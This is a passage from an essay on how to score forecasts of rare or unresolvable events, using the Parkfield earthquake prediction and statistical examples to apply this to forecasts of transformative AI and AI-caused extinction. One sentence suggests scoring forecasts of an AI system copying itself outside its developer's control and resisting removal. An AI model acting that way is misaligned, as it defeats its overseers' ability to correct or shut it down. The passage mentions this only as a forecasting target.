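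Lerch and colleagues give a general formula for the best report when a forecast spreads probability over many outcomes. The forecaster starts with his true beliefs, removes the outcomes that nobody will check and scales up the rest until they add to 100%. L, the forecaster from the previous section, gives the event a 3% chance each year, or 26% within ten years. If we score him only if the event happens in that time, his best report is that it certainly will, with a probability of 11.4% for the first year, falling to 8.7% for the tenth.

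The same paper simulates 10,000 cases to show how large the effect can be. Each outcome is the sum of unpredictable noise, which accounts for two-thirds of the variation, and a signal that a good forecaster can know in advance. One forecaster knows the signal and reports it honestly. Another knows only the long-run distribution of outcomes. The third knows the signal but deliberately adds 2.5 to it every time, a huge exaggeration given that only one outcome in twenty exceeds 1.64.

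| Forecaster | Log score, all cases | Log score, highest 5% | Average error, all cases | Average error, highest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, knows the signal | −1.22 | −2.30 | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Knows only the long run | −1.42 | −3.03 | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Exaggerator | −5.90 | −1.88 | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The exaggerator scores by far the worst over all cases but the best among the highest 5% of outcomes. Most outcomes that extreme happen because the noise was large and positive, which the honest forecaster could not have known. But when the signal explains most of the variation, the honest forecaster scores best even among the extremes. The timing of transformative AI is probably closer to the noisy case, given how much people disagree about when it will arrive.

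The problem also appears in real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models of the American economy over 106 quarters, from 1985 to 2011. Over the whole period, a model whose parameters could drift over time gave the best forecasts of current-quarter growth. Its CRPS, for which lower is better, was 0.292, compared with 0.330 for a simpler model with fixed parameters. In the roughly 10% of quarters when growth was below 0.1%, the simpler model did slightly better, scoring 0.654 against 0.659, and its lead was wider for forecasts four quarters ahead.

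The inflation results were stranger. The model that was worst at forecasting current-quarter inflation overall was the best in quarters when inflation was very high. In those quarters, all four models also seemed to forecast inflation better four quarters ahead than in the current quarter, even though the current-quarter forecasts used more recent data. That is implausible, so the selection probably produced the ranking.

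A scorer can emphasise extreme events without rewarding exaggeration by keeping every case but merging all the ordinary outcomes into one, much as the censored log score merges all dates after the scoring date. Under such a score the honest forecaster in the simulation again beats the exaggerator, with −0.16 against −2.21. However, these scores were not consistently better than the ordinary log score at telling good forecasts from bad. When the sample contains no extreme event, as with forecasts of human extinction today, the best score goes to whoever gave extreme events the least probability.

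### The same mistake among non-events

Critics of AI forecasters usually select cases where the predicted event did not happen, because the catastrophe hasn't happened. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, explains the resulting error with supermarket sales. Among items that sold none on a given day, every forecast above zero was too high and none could be too low, even if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated.

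Probabilities behave in the same way. Here is an invented forecaster who answers 1,000 questions and is perfectly calibrated.

| | Questions she gave 5% | Questions she gave 40% | Her average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happened | 40 | 80 | 28% |
| Event did not happen | 760 | 120 | 10% |
| All questions | 800 | 200 | 12% |

A critic who looks only at the first row could say that she failed to foresee the events that happened, since she gave them an average probability of 28%. Another could look only at the second row and call her an alarmist. Tichy recommends grouping forecasts by what the forecaster said and then checking how often the events happened, which is the usual test of calibration.

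All forecasts of AI catastrophe that have expired so far are in the second row. The complaint "You said 10% and nothing happened" therefore applies to every forecaster who said more than zero, including one who said 0.1%. To see how much a year without a catastrophe should count against any of them, we have to compare the forecasters with each other, as the likelihood ratio does, rather than with a forecast of zero.

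### People who called the big one

If transformative AI or a disaster arrives, journalists will look for people who saw it coming. Research on economic forecasting suggests this is a poor way to find good forecasters. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of bad judgement. They derive this from a model of forecasting and support it with two laboratory experiments and data from the Wall Street Journal's surveys of economists.

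The reasoning behind the model is that extreme outcomes are rare, so forecasters who weigh all their information seldom predict them. As NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains, forecasters who overreact to signals predict them much more often, and so make more of the correct predictions. Suppose an extreme event happens in 50 years out of 1,000. A rash forecaster picks 300 years at random, predicts an extreme event in each, and is right 15 times. A careful forecaster predicts extreme events in only ten years and is right five times. The rash forecaster made 15 of the 20 correct predictions, even though only 5% of that forecaster's predictions were right, compared with half of the careful forecaster's.

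In the experiments, people whose wild bets succeeded were, on average, the worst predictors. Denrell and Fang's field data came from seven consecutive surveys in which about 50 economists forecast figures such as inflation and unemployment, according to the podcast Freakonomics. Those who correctly predicted extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate overall. The economist with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, had the worst record of all. His forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others, according to *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013). Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted unusually high inflation after visiting a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand. In the two surveys before that, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

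Daily Speculations, an investors' blog, objects that the data cover only three years, from 2002 to 2005, and that the measure almost guarantees the result. Denrell and Fang counted how often each economist's forecast and the outcome were both more than 20% away from the average forecast. The correlation between this count and the economist's average error was 0.53. An economist who often departs from the average will probably have both a high count and a high average error. This is a reasonable criticism of the correlation as evidence about judgement, but it gives no reason to admire the hits, which aren't evidence of skill if frequent bold forecasts are enough to produce both hits and errors.

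Forecasters may also make bold predictions strategically. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2004), in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, show that in a contest where only the winner gets a prize, forecasters spread their forecasts further apart than their beliefs. If they instead want to look well informed, and their audience expects honesty, they shade their forecasts towards the common view. Forecasters could therefore exaggerate their AI predictions to stand out or moderate them to fit in, so the predictions are weak evidence of their private beliefs.

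These findings carry over only partly to someone who says "soon" for years and is finally right. The economists Denrell and Fang studied made many forecasts of quantities that could turn out high or low, so their overall accuracy was easy to measure, but transformative AI will arrive at most once. Many people inside the AI companies also now expect it soon, so predicting that departs less from the common view than it did in 2015.

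The rule that one hit shouldn't erase the earlier record still applies. S, the other forecaster from the previous section, gives the event a 20% chance each year. If it comes in year 15, reporters will want to interview her, but L will still have the better log score. S scores better only if the event comes within ten years.

### Giving a permanent alarm no credit

The economist Steven Levitt recalled on Freakonomics that his mother predicted a stock-market crash every year. She was right twice in 15 years and talked a lot about those two predictions. If we looked only at the years when the market crashed, her record would be perfect.

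Seismologists have a method for cases like hers, because anyone can "predict" every earthquake by declaring an alarm and never ending it. The Molchan diagram plots the share of earthquakes a forecaster missed against the share of time spent under alarm. Molchan and Keilis-Borok (2008) explain in *Earthquake Prediction* that guessing at random puts a forecaster on the diagonal, where the two shares add up to one. For example, an alarm that is on at random 30% of the time will miss about 70% of the earthquakes. A common measure of efficiency is one minus the sum of the two shares. Here is that measure for an invented region with four large earthquakes in 40 years.

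| Strategy | Earthquakes missed | Time under alarm | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm always on | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Alarm never on | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Alarm on at random for 12 years | 70% on average | 30% | 0 on average |
| Alarm on for 12 well-chosen years | 25% | 30% | 0.45 |

The diagram treats the permanent alarmist and the permanent sceptic alike, by giving both of them nothing. Levitt's mother would also get zero.

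Some related measures are easier to exploit. *ANADEF* (2026), a paper about a new earthquake alarm, warns against relying on the share of earthquakes caught divided by the share of time under alarm, because this ratio becomes enormous when alarms are very short. A single one-month alarm in the 40 years that happened to catch one of the four earthquakes would have a ratio of 120, while the alarm with well-chosen years would have a ratio of only 2.5. The efficiency measure instead subtracts the second share from the first. It gives the one-month alarm 0.25 and the well-chosen years 0.45, which is a more sensible ranking.

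A good efficiency can still be due to luck. To test a single alarm, *Testing Alarm-Based Earthquake Predictions* (Zechar and Jordan, 2008) uses the binomial distribution to calculate how often a random alarm of the same length would do as well. A random alarm covering 30% of the time would catch at least three of four earthquakes about 8% of the time. The method also works for probabilities. The scorer turns them into alarms by choosing a threshold, such as 10% a year, and then varies the threshold.

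When the test is applied to a single event, such as the arrival of transformative AI, the chance that a random alarm covers the event is the share of time under alarm. Suppose someone declares an alarm from 2020 until transformative AI arrives in 2030. If we start counting in 2015, the alarm covers 11 of 16 years, so a random one would have had a 69% chance of success. If we start in 1956, when AI research began, it covers 11 of 75 years, and the chance is 15%. A scorer could therefore make the forecaster look better by choosing the earlier start year, or worse by choosing the later one.

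Seismologists can partly solve this problem by weighting each place and time by the number of earthquakes that a simple reference model expects there, instead of weighting them all equally. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025), a review of the field, describes this method. For AI, one could weight each year by a baseline hazard, such as one of Davidson's. Under a baseline that starts around 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, years like 1960 would get zero weight. But the scorer would have to choose the baseline before the event.

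The diagram has two larger limitations for AI. It can't score anyone until at least one event has happened, because it uses the share of events that a forecaster missed. It also tests only whether a forecaster can tell dangerous times from safe ones. If the hazard really is 10% every year, someone who says so is right but will get zero, because no year is more dangerous than another. The log score would reward her for knowing the level of the risk. A permanent alarm should therefore get the diagram's zero unless it comes with a probability, in which case it should get a log score.

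### When only survivors keep score

Human extinction takes selection to its limit, because nobody could score a forecast after it. Suppose a forecaster believes that extinction has probability *q* and reports *r*. If people survive, the log score is ln(1 − *r*). If they don't, there is no score. The expected score is therefore

(1 − *q*) ln(1 − *r*)

The logarithm is at most zero, and it equals zero only when *r* is 0%. Unless the forecaster thinks extinction is certain, the best report is 0%, whether *q* is one in a million or 90%. The same is true under the Brier score, where the expected penalty is (1 − *q*)*r*². Deleting the cases where the event happens reverses the forecaster's dilemma, in which deleting the cases where it doesn't happen makes 100% the best report.

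The ranking among survivors is wrong even if every forecaster is honest. Suppose that the true chance of extinction over a decade is 10%.

| Stated chance | Log score if people survive | Log score if they don't | True average | Average that anyone records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.105 | −2.30 | −0.33 | −0.105 |
| 1% | −0.010 | −4.61 | −0.47 | −0.010 |
| 0.1% | −0.001 | −6.91 | −0.69 | −0.001 |

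The forecaster who said 10% is the best of the three, but she scores worst whenever anyone is left to check. Evan Hubinger will likewise score worse than a sceptic in 2036 if people are still alive to compare their figures. That doesn't make his figure right, because he would also score worse if the true chance were 0.1%.

Forecasts of transformative AI do not have this problem if people survive its arrival. Forecasts of disasters that kill many people but leave others to keep records do not have it either. Christiano's forecast of an AI takeover might, because people might survive a takeover but not be free to publish the scores.

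Scoring forecasts only if people survive removes the forecasters' incentive to report their probabilities honestly. Whether survival is evidence about the risk is a separate question. A likelihood ratio can still compare the probabilities that two forecasters gave to survival, even if nobody would have been left to calculate it after a catastrophe.

### Does our survival show that we were safe?

Some researchers think survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The argument comes from *Anthropic shadow* (2010), a paper by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom about asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. People estimate such risks partly from how often the events have happened. But according to the EA Forum's entry on *anthropic shadow*, an event that killed all observers and prevented new ones from evolving would leave nobody to find the traces. Anyone who looks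 at the past will therefore see one without such events.

The effect can be large. Suppose a certain kind of catastrophe had a 50% chance of happening in some past era, and would have prevented us from existing in nine cases out of ten. Of 1,000 planets like ours, 500 would have avoided the catastrophe and 50 would have survived it. Only about 9% of the planets with observers (50 of 550) would have the catastrophe in their past. Observers who took 9% as the true frequency would badly underestimate the danger.

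Our survival may still be evidence, even though we could not have observed anything else. Some people conclude that it is not, but the philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad is a good reason to doubt them. Fifty marksmen aim at a prisoner and all miss. He could not have observed any other result, but he would be foolish not to suspect that they missed on purpose.

A numerical example gives the same result. Suppose 500 planets face an extinction risk of 10% a year and another 500 face none. After ten years, about 174 of the dangerous planets are still inhabited, along with all 500 safe ones. A survivor who doesn't know which kind of planet she is on should be 74% confident that hers is safe, up from 50%. She would reach the same figure by applying the likelihood ratio as if survival were ordinary evidence. The people on the 174 dangerous planets will underestimate their risk, but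 they are a minority of survivors.

With only one planet, the answer depends on how we should reason from our own existence, and philosophers disagree about that. Under the self-indication assumption, we should favour hypotheses on which more people like us exist, so safe hypotheses gain as much as they do in the planet example. Under its main rival, the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we had been picked at random from some group of actual observers. If that group includes people who lived before the danger began, a random member is less likely to live after it under the dangerous hypothesis, so survival again counts in full as evidence of safety. If the group contains only people who live after the danger, their survival is not evidence either way. The researcher Jessica Taylor argued in 2023 that even the self-sampling assumption gives little support to an anthropic shadow.

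The critics seem to have the better case, since the argument depends on a rather artificial choice of group. Ćirković and his colleagues are still right that a raw count of past extinctions is a biased estimate.

This dispute matters little for AI, because systems that could plausibly kill everyone have existed for a few years at most, if at all. Even if survival were no evidence, the ratio by which a quiet year favours a 1% forecast over a 10% one would fall only from 1.1 to 1. The shadow also covers only disasters that leave no observers. Someone who predicted that transformative AI would arrive by 2020, or that AI would kill a million people by then, can't use it as an excuse.

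### Scoring against other people's forecasts

Reciprocal scoring is meant to restore the incentive for honesty without waiting for the outcome. Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed it in 2021. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into groups that can't communicate with each other, and score each person on how closely they predict the median forecast of another group. The organisers can calculate this score within days, even for a question about extinction.

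Scoring forecasters on how well they predict each other's answers works if each forecaster expects the others to reason carefully from the same evidence. Her best guess at their answer is then the one she reached by reasoning carefully herself. In a test on questions with known answers, Karger and his colleagues found that forecasters scored this way were about as accurate as those scored on the outcomes.

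The method is much weaker when the groups are known to disagree. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting exercise that used reciprocal scoring, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. An expert who believes 3% should still answer 0.38% when predicting the superforecasters, and the reverse applies to superforecasters predicting the experts. Both can score very well without either group learning whether its own forecast is accurate.

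For the same reason, a lone dissenter has to hide her view to score well. If she believes 20% and expects the other group's median to be 2%, she can expect a squared-error penalty of 0.18², or about 0.03, for answering 20% and none for answering 2%. Her penalty would be the same if the others were overconfident and she alone had noticed. The scoring also allows bad equilibria, such as one where everyone's best answer is 0% because they expect everyone else to say 0%. Organisers can ask for private beliefs separately, as they did in the tournament, but those answers are not scored.

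Reciprocal scoring is useful for making people think about an unresolvable question and for testing whether they understand their opponents. It cannot reveal an error about extinction that the whole group shares.

### Bets that pay the pessimist first

Someone who bets that the world will end could not collect after winning, so the bet is worth making for her only if the other side pays her at the start. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 in such a bet. Yudkowsky will owe Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if misaligned AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030.

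Yudkowsky is paid before the outcome, so he can benefit even if he is right. But the bet is also a loan, and repaying double after 13 years amounts to interest of about 5.5% a year above inflation. Whether either side should accept depends on what else they could do with the money. The break-even point is the probability *p* that Yudkowsky is right at which (1 − *p*) × $200 equals what $100 would otherwise have grown to.

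| Real interest rate available elsewhere | Chance of doom at which the bet breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | About 0% |

At an interest rate of 4%, Yudkowsky should accept the bet if he thinks the chance of doom by 2030 is above 17%, and Caplan should accept if he thinks it is below that. But if Yudkowsky could borrow only at 5.5%, he could accept even if he thought doom was almost impossible. The bet therefore shows much less about his probability than it seems to. Also, with only $100 at stake, either man might have accepted just to make a point.

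One can design a version that rewards an exact probability. The forecaster states a chance of extinction, *r*. For a stake of $1,000, she receives 1,000 × (2*r* − *r*²) dollars now and repays 1,000 × 2*r* dollars if people survive. If she believes the chance is *q*, her expected profit, ignoring interest, is

1,000 × (2*qr* − *r*²) = 1,000 × [*q*² − (*r* − *q*)²]

The expected score is highest when *r* equals *q*, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. The rule is a Brier score rearranged so that forecasters receive the reward for a high forecast before a catastrophe could kill anyone.

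Interest undermines this design. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of extinction receives $190 now, repays $200 if people survive, and has an expected profit of $10 if that probability is correct. If the repayment is ten years away, investing the $190 at 2% would earn her $42. Someone who thinks extinction is impossible would therefore claim 10% to get such a cheap loan. The organiser can add interest to the repayment, but an error of half a percentage point in the rate would be worth about as much as the $10 reward.

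Whoever pays first also needs to trust that the pessimist will still have the money years later. Collateral is the usual solution, but a pessimist who has to lock up $200 to receive $100 has less to spend before the predicted catastrophe than if she had refused to bet. Large bets are therefore practical only for pessimists whom others trust to repay without collateral. Public bets are still worth making because both sides must at least agree on a deadline and a definition.

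### Forecasts of smaller disasters

The most promising remedy is to score forecasts of events that would leave people alive to check the outcome. A forecaster who fears extinction could also give probabilities that an AI system will cause a disaster killing at least 1,000 people, or will copy itself outside its developer's control and resist removal for a month. Ordinary log scores work for these forecasts, and nobody has an incentive to say 0%.

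Forecasts of smaller disasters are evidence about extinction risk only if the forecaster says beforehand how the two are related. Suppose she puts extinction at 1% a year and expects disasters killing at least 1,000 people to be ten times as frequent. That implies about a 10% chance of such a disaster each year. On her forecasts, the chance of ten years without one would be 35%, compared with 90% for ten years without extinction. This makes her view of extinction easier to test, but only her view of smaller disasters is tested directly. If they happen at the rate she predicted, she might still be wrong that one in ten would kill everyone.

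Seismologists use a similar approach when large earthquakes are too rare to test a prediction algorithm in one region. They apply the same algorithm in many regions at once, as Molchan and Keilis-Borok note. AI forecasting has no equivalent set of regions, so smaller events have to take their place.

The approach does not suit forecasters who expect a capable AI to behave well until it is strong enough to overpower humans, because there may then be no smaller disasters first. They may be right, but if they treat a quiet decade as irrelevant, they can't later cite the first serious accident as confirmation.

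### Are extinction probabilities too unreliable to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They considered three ways to make such an estimate. Insurers can count similar past events, but there are no past extinctions from AI to count. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids using physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third way is to rely on a forecaster's judgement, which people can trust only if they can measure its accuracy on similar questions.

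Good forecasting of elections or wars doesn't establish this skill, because small probabilities are very hard to check. Suppose one forecaster gives 1% to each of a long series of independent, unlikely events, and another gives 0.01%. About 300 events in a row would have to not happen before the record favoured the second forecaster by 20 to 1, and their Brier scores would still be almost the same. Yet a government would treat a 1% chance of extinction very differently from a 0.01% chance.

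Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates, even if the risk turns out to be negligible. They object to burdensome restrictions that only a particular estimate could justify.

This is good advice where such policies exist, but some decisions depend on the probability. A long pause in training the most powerful systems would be an obvious mistake if the risk were 0.01% and possibly worthwhile if it were 10%. A government that refuses to pause because nobody can validate the 10% is acting as if the risk were low, which nobody can validate either. The objection applies equally to Marcus's confidence that AI won't kill all humans and to Hubinger's 10%. The principle that whoever wants to restrict others should bear the burden of proof is about politics and gives no information about the size of the risk.

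The objection is also weaker against high probabilities over short periods. Nobody can distinguish a 1% chance per century from a 0.01% chance by waiting. But if someone said every January that there was a 20% chance of extinction that year, ten years without extinction would be strong evidence against them, and people could reasonably stop listening. There can never be equally direct evidence against a forecaster who says extinction is impossible, because nobody would survive to observe it.

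## An event that arrives after the deadline: the Parkfield earthquake forecast

If transformative AI arrives some years after a forecaster's deadline, she and her critics will probably disagree about whether she was right. Seismologists have already had this argument about an earthquake. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, Bakun and Lindh (1985) forecast with 95% confidence that an earthquake of about magnitude 6 would strike Parkfield, a small town on California's San Andreas fault, before 1993. No such earthquake struck until September 28, 2004.

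### How the forecasters reached 95%

Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck Parkfield in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, at intervals averaging 22 years. Bakun and Lindh of the US Geological Survey (USGS) thought these were repeats of the same event. In their model, the slow movement of the Earth's plates adds stress to the fault at a constant rate. When the stress reaches a fixed limit, the fault slips by about 60 centimetres and the cycle starts again.

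The 1934 earthquake did not fit, because it came only 12 years after the one before it. Bakun and Lindh suggested that a smaller earthquake nearby had set it off early. The 1966 earthquake then seemed to be back on schedule, since the 44 years from 1922 to 1966 are twice 22. They numbered the earthquakes from 1 to 6, left out number 5 and fitted a straight line to the other five dates:

date = 1836.2 + 21.7 × number

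For number 7, the line gives the beginning of 1988. The 95% interval was 5.2 years either side, from late 1982 to early 1993.

Leaving out the 1934 earthquake hardly changed the predicted date, but it made the forecast look far more precise. *Updating Seismic Hazard at Parkfield*, by González, Gómez and Pacheco, lists the exact dates of all six earthquakes. If we treat the five intervals between them as independent draws from a bell curve, the central estimate is still 1988, but the 95% interval runs from 1966 to 2010, which includes the 2004 earthquake.

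Bakun and Lindh cautioned in an endnote that the significance of the 95% calculation was "extremely limited" because they had so few dates. The endnote also gives two lower figures for the chance of an earthquake by early 1993, 67% from another analysis and 31% if earthquakes struck at random at the average rate. But people remembered the 95% figure. A federal advisory panel endorsed the forecast, and the USGS history of the project describes the forecast as unusually precise and confident.

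### Savage's objections

The geophysicist James Savage argued in *The Parkfield prediction fallacy* (1993) that the deadline itself was too late. The forecast's 95% interval left a 2.5% chance that the earthquake would come before late 1982 and a 2.5% chance that it would come after early 1993. But by 1985 the earthquake had clearly not come early, so the forecast could fail only if it came late. Savage thought the forecasters should therefore have used a one-sided limit, with the whole 5% on the late side. That limit would have expired in October 1991, 14 months before the official deadline.

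He also objected to leaving out 1934. In *Criticism of some forecasts of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council* (Savage, 1991), he estimated that a less contrived forecast would have given the earthquake about a 60% chance of occurring from 1985 to 1992, give or take 20 points. He published this before the deadline, but after six years had passed without the earthquake. In 1993 he added that even if the earthquake came soon, less contrived explanations would account for it better, so a late earthquake would not have changed his mind about the model.

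### The 1993 revision

In October 1992, a magnitude 4.7 earthquake at Parkfield triggered a public warning of a 37% chance of a magnitude 6 earthquake within 72 hours. The warning was a false alarm, as Roeloffs and Langbein report in *The Earthquake Prediction Experiment at Parkfield, California*, and the official forecast window closed on December 31 without the predicted earthquake.

The National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council (NEPEC), which had endorsed the forecast, had already set up a working group to review it. NEPEC's *Earthquake Research at Parkfield, 1993 and Beyond* (1993) concludes that the model was too simple. The model required every earthquake to release the same amount of stress, but surveys showed that the 1934 and 1966 earthquakes had moved the ground by different amounts. The working group said that the forecasters should have estimated the chance that their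 model was wrong, which would have widened the forecast window.

The group still considered Parkfield the most likely place in the United States for a moderate earthquake. Several statistical models that accounted for the years without an earthquake gave a chance of around 10% a year. The group warned that this was too low to guarantee an earthquake within a few years, and advised the USGS to treat the project as a long-term commitment.

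The earthquake did not come until 2004. At 10% a year, the chance of eleven years without it, from 1993 through 2003, is 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31, so the wait was not very surprising under the revised figure.

### The scores

We can compare three forecasts using the censored log score, which is the log of the probability a forecaster gave to what has happened so far. The first row of the table uses the curve implied by Bakun and Lindh's interval, a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. This is a bell curve with fat tails that statisticians use for very small samples. We calculate all three scores from January 1985, given that the earthquake had not happened by then.

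| Forecast | Chance of no earthquake from 1985 to 1992 | Log score at the end of 1992 | Log score after the 2004 earthquake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original distribution | 3% | −3.51 | −8.51 |
| 10% a year | 43% | −0.84 | −4.30 |
| 1 in 22 each year | 69% | −0.37 | −3.97 |

The original forecast was already far behind in 1992, and it fell further behind when the earthquake came in 2004, because it had given only about a 1 in 800 chance of a wait that long. The simple average rate did best, partly through luck. The earthquake came in the twentieth year, so the best possible constant rate was 1 in 20 per year, which was close to the average.

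The second row makes the working group look better than it should, because nobody had published the 10% figure in 1985. If we count only from 1993, the 10% forecast scores −3.46, narrowly beating 1 in 22, which scores −3.60. A forecaster who used the original distribution through 1992 and 10% a year after that would score −6.97. Revising would have improved her score by 1.54 points, but the score would still include the loss from the first eight years.

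Jackson argued in *Hypothesis testing and earthquake prediction* that we can draw only weak conclusions from one failure of a 95% forecast. That seems too generous to the Parkfield forecast, because the eight years without the earthquake favoured the 1-in-22 annual rate over the original distribution by a ratio of 23. But he was right that success would have proved little. An earthquake before 1993 would have favoured the original distribution by a ratio of only about 3, because a random earthquake in those years was fairly likely.

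The scores also depend on the shape of the forecasters' probability curve, which they barely discussed. If we replace it with an ordinary bell curve that has the same 95% interval, the score at the end of 1992 is −3.38, almost the same as before, but the score after the 2004 earthquake is −20.9. A forecaster who publishes only a 95% interval leaves the scorer to decide how heavily to penalize a very late event.

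### The chance that the model is wrong

The working group did not calculate what the forecast would have been with an allowance for model error, but it is easy to try. Suppose that Bakun and Lindh had given their model a 70% chance of being right, and had otherwise expected earthquakes at random once every 22 years on average. The chance of no earthquake from 1985 to 1992 would have been

0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 69% ≈ 23%

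They would then have announced a 77% chance of an earthquake before 1993. Their log score would have been −1.48 at the end of 1992 and −5.15 after the 2004 earthquake, much better than −3.51 and −8.51.

Under the mixture, confidence in the model falls from 70% to 9% after eight quiet years, and the chance of an earthquake in 1993 is about 7%, not far from the working group's 10%. The original model alone would have put that chance at 36%. A forecaster who never doubts the model has to raise the probability of the event after each quiet year, at least for a while, even though the quiet may be a sign that the model is wrong.

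AI forecasts that come from a formal model need the same allowance, because even a wide spread of dates within a model does not account for the possibility that the model is wrong. Eli Lifland's median forecast for AGI moved four years later over seven months, largely because his group corrected an error of this kind in its model.

### Did the 2004 earthquake fulfil the forecast?

Two days after the earthquake, USGS described it in a press release headline as "Fulfilling USGS' Parkfield Forecast". NASA Earth Observatory acknowledged that the earthquake was more than a decade late, but said its magnitude and behaviour had fulfilled the prediction.

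Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, disagreed. They gave several reasons besides the missed deadline:

- The earthquake differed in character from the one that Bakun and Lindh had described.
- A simple hypothesis of random earthquakes would also have led people to expect it.
- The prediction was too vague in several respects to count as a proper earthquake prediction.

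The 2004 earthquake ruptured the fault from southeast to northwest, the opposite direction from the earthquakes of 1922, 1934 and 1966. It also had no foreshock, whereas the 1934 and 1966 earthquakes each followed a magnitude 5 foreshock by 17 minutes. There is also some doubt about whether Parkfield has a special kind of earthquake that repeats. According to *Characteristic earthquake model, 1884 -- 2011, R.I.P* (2012), the magnitudes recorded there from 1967 to 2005 fit the ordinary pattern of many small earthquakes and few large ones, without the surplus of magnitude 6 events that the characteristic earthquake model implies.

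The case for partial credit is that the forecast got the place and the size right. *Comparison with the forecast*, by the California Integrated Seismic Network, says the forecast got some elements right, since the earthquake broke the same section of the fault at a similar magnitude, but that the timing "clearly failed". This seems the fairest verdict. The forecast also led the USGS and its partners to fill the area with instruments, and Harris and Arrowsmith (2006), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake*, called the 2004 earthquake the best recorded in the world up to that time. Lindh himself later titled an article *Success and failure at Parkfield* (2005).

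A large earthquake at nearby Coalinga in 1983 changed the stress on the fault, and some researchers think it postponed the next Parkfield earthquake by up to a few years. Harris and Arrowsmith point out that a delay of that size would not explain why the earthquake came as late as 2004. Bakun and Lindh also knew about Coalinga when they made their forecast, and wrote that its effect on the timing was unknown. Forecasters can fairly ask for leniency when something unforeseeable delays an event, but they should account for known uncertainties in their original probabilities.

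### Credit for being late

A late arrival vindicates the claim that the event was coming and leaves the stated timing wrong. The log score can show both parts separately, because the probability of a particular date is the chance that the event ever happens multiplied by the chance of that date if it does. The log of the product is a sum:

ln P(date) = ln P(ever) + ln P(date, if ever)

In an invented example, transformative AI arrives in 2040. An enthusiast had been 99% sure that it would come, but she expected it before 2030 and gave only a 0.2% chance to its arriving in 2040. A sceptic had put the chance that it would ever come at 40%, and the chance that it would come in 2040 at 1%.

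| | Whether it would come | When it would come | Total log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | −0.01 | −6.20 | −6.21 |
| Sceptic | −0.92 | −3.69 | −4.61 |

The enthusiast beats the sceptic by 0.91 on whether transformative AI would come, but loses by 2.52 on when. The sceptic was too doubtful that it would come, but anyone who planned around the enthusiast's dates would have been misled. A forecaster who gave it a 99% chance of coming and spread her dates more widely would have beaten them both.

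Predicting that an earthquake would eventually hit Parkfield deserved little credit because hardly anyone disputed it. With a 1 in 22 chance each year, the chance of at least one earthquake within a century is 99%. People do dispute whether transformative AI will ever arrive, so forecasters who said it would should get more credit if it does, even if it comes late. A critic who said only "not by 2030" made no claim about whether it would ever arrive, so he gets no credit on that question if it arrives in 2031.

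According to *Forecasting ability of a multi-renewal seismicity model for Italy* (2013), another working group in 1988 gave Parkfield a 90% chance of an earthquake between 1988 and 2018. The 2004 earthquake fell within this wide window, so the forecast was correct and scores −0.11. But a constant chance of 1 in 22 each year gives 75% over the same thirty years and scores −0.28, so the correct forecast is only slight evidence of skill.

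### Where the comparison with AI fails

Parkfield's forecasters had a record of six earlier earthquakes at the same place, knew the mechanism, and could measure how much strain had built up since 1966. Transformative AI has no earlier case to learn from. Researchers can measure the computing power that companies use, but no one knows how much is enough to produce transformative AI, or whether computing power is the right thing to measure.

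This makes AI forecasts harder to score as well as harder to make. Anyone can compare a Parkfield forecast with the average rate of one earthquake every 22 years. AI has no such neutral baseline, and Davidson's starting assumptions for AGI give very different ones. Unlike earthquake forecasts, AI forecasts can also affect what they predict, because governments and companies can speed up or slow down AI development in response.

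Parkfield forecasters will also get another earthquake to test their models on. *The next M6 Parkfield Earthquake* (Hearn, 2026) describes how the USGS is preparing for it, and González and colleagues put the chance at 8.5–10% a year by around 2030. Transformative AI can arrive only once, so forecasters won't be able to refit their models to its date and try again.

The Parkfield forecast is famous partly because its deadline passed, so we can't use it to estimate how often confident forecasts come true late. It does show that forecasters with a short record of past events and a plausible mechanism can set far too narrow a window. AI forecasters have no past events to work from, so they have even less excuse for a narrow window, whether they predict transformative AI or catastrophe within three years or say that neither will happen for fifty.

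## Scoring predictions about the path to the event

Predictions about milestones can separate forecasters faster than waiting for the event itself. S and L, the two invented forecasters from earlier, give transformative AI a 20% and a 3% chance each year, so a year without it favours L by a likelihood ratio of only 0.97/0.80, or about 1.2. Suppose S also gives an 80% chance that AI will pass a certain test by the end of the year, and L gives 20%. Whether or not AI passes, the result will favour one of them by a ratio of 4, about as much as seven years without transformative AI would favour L.

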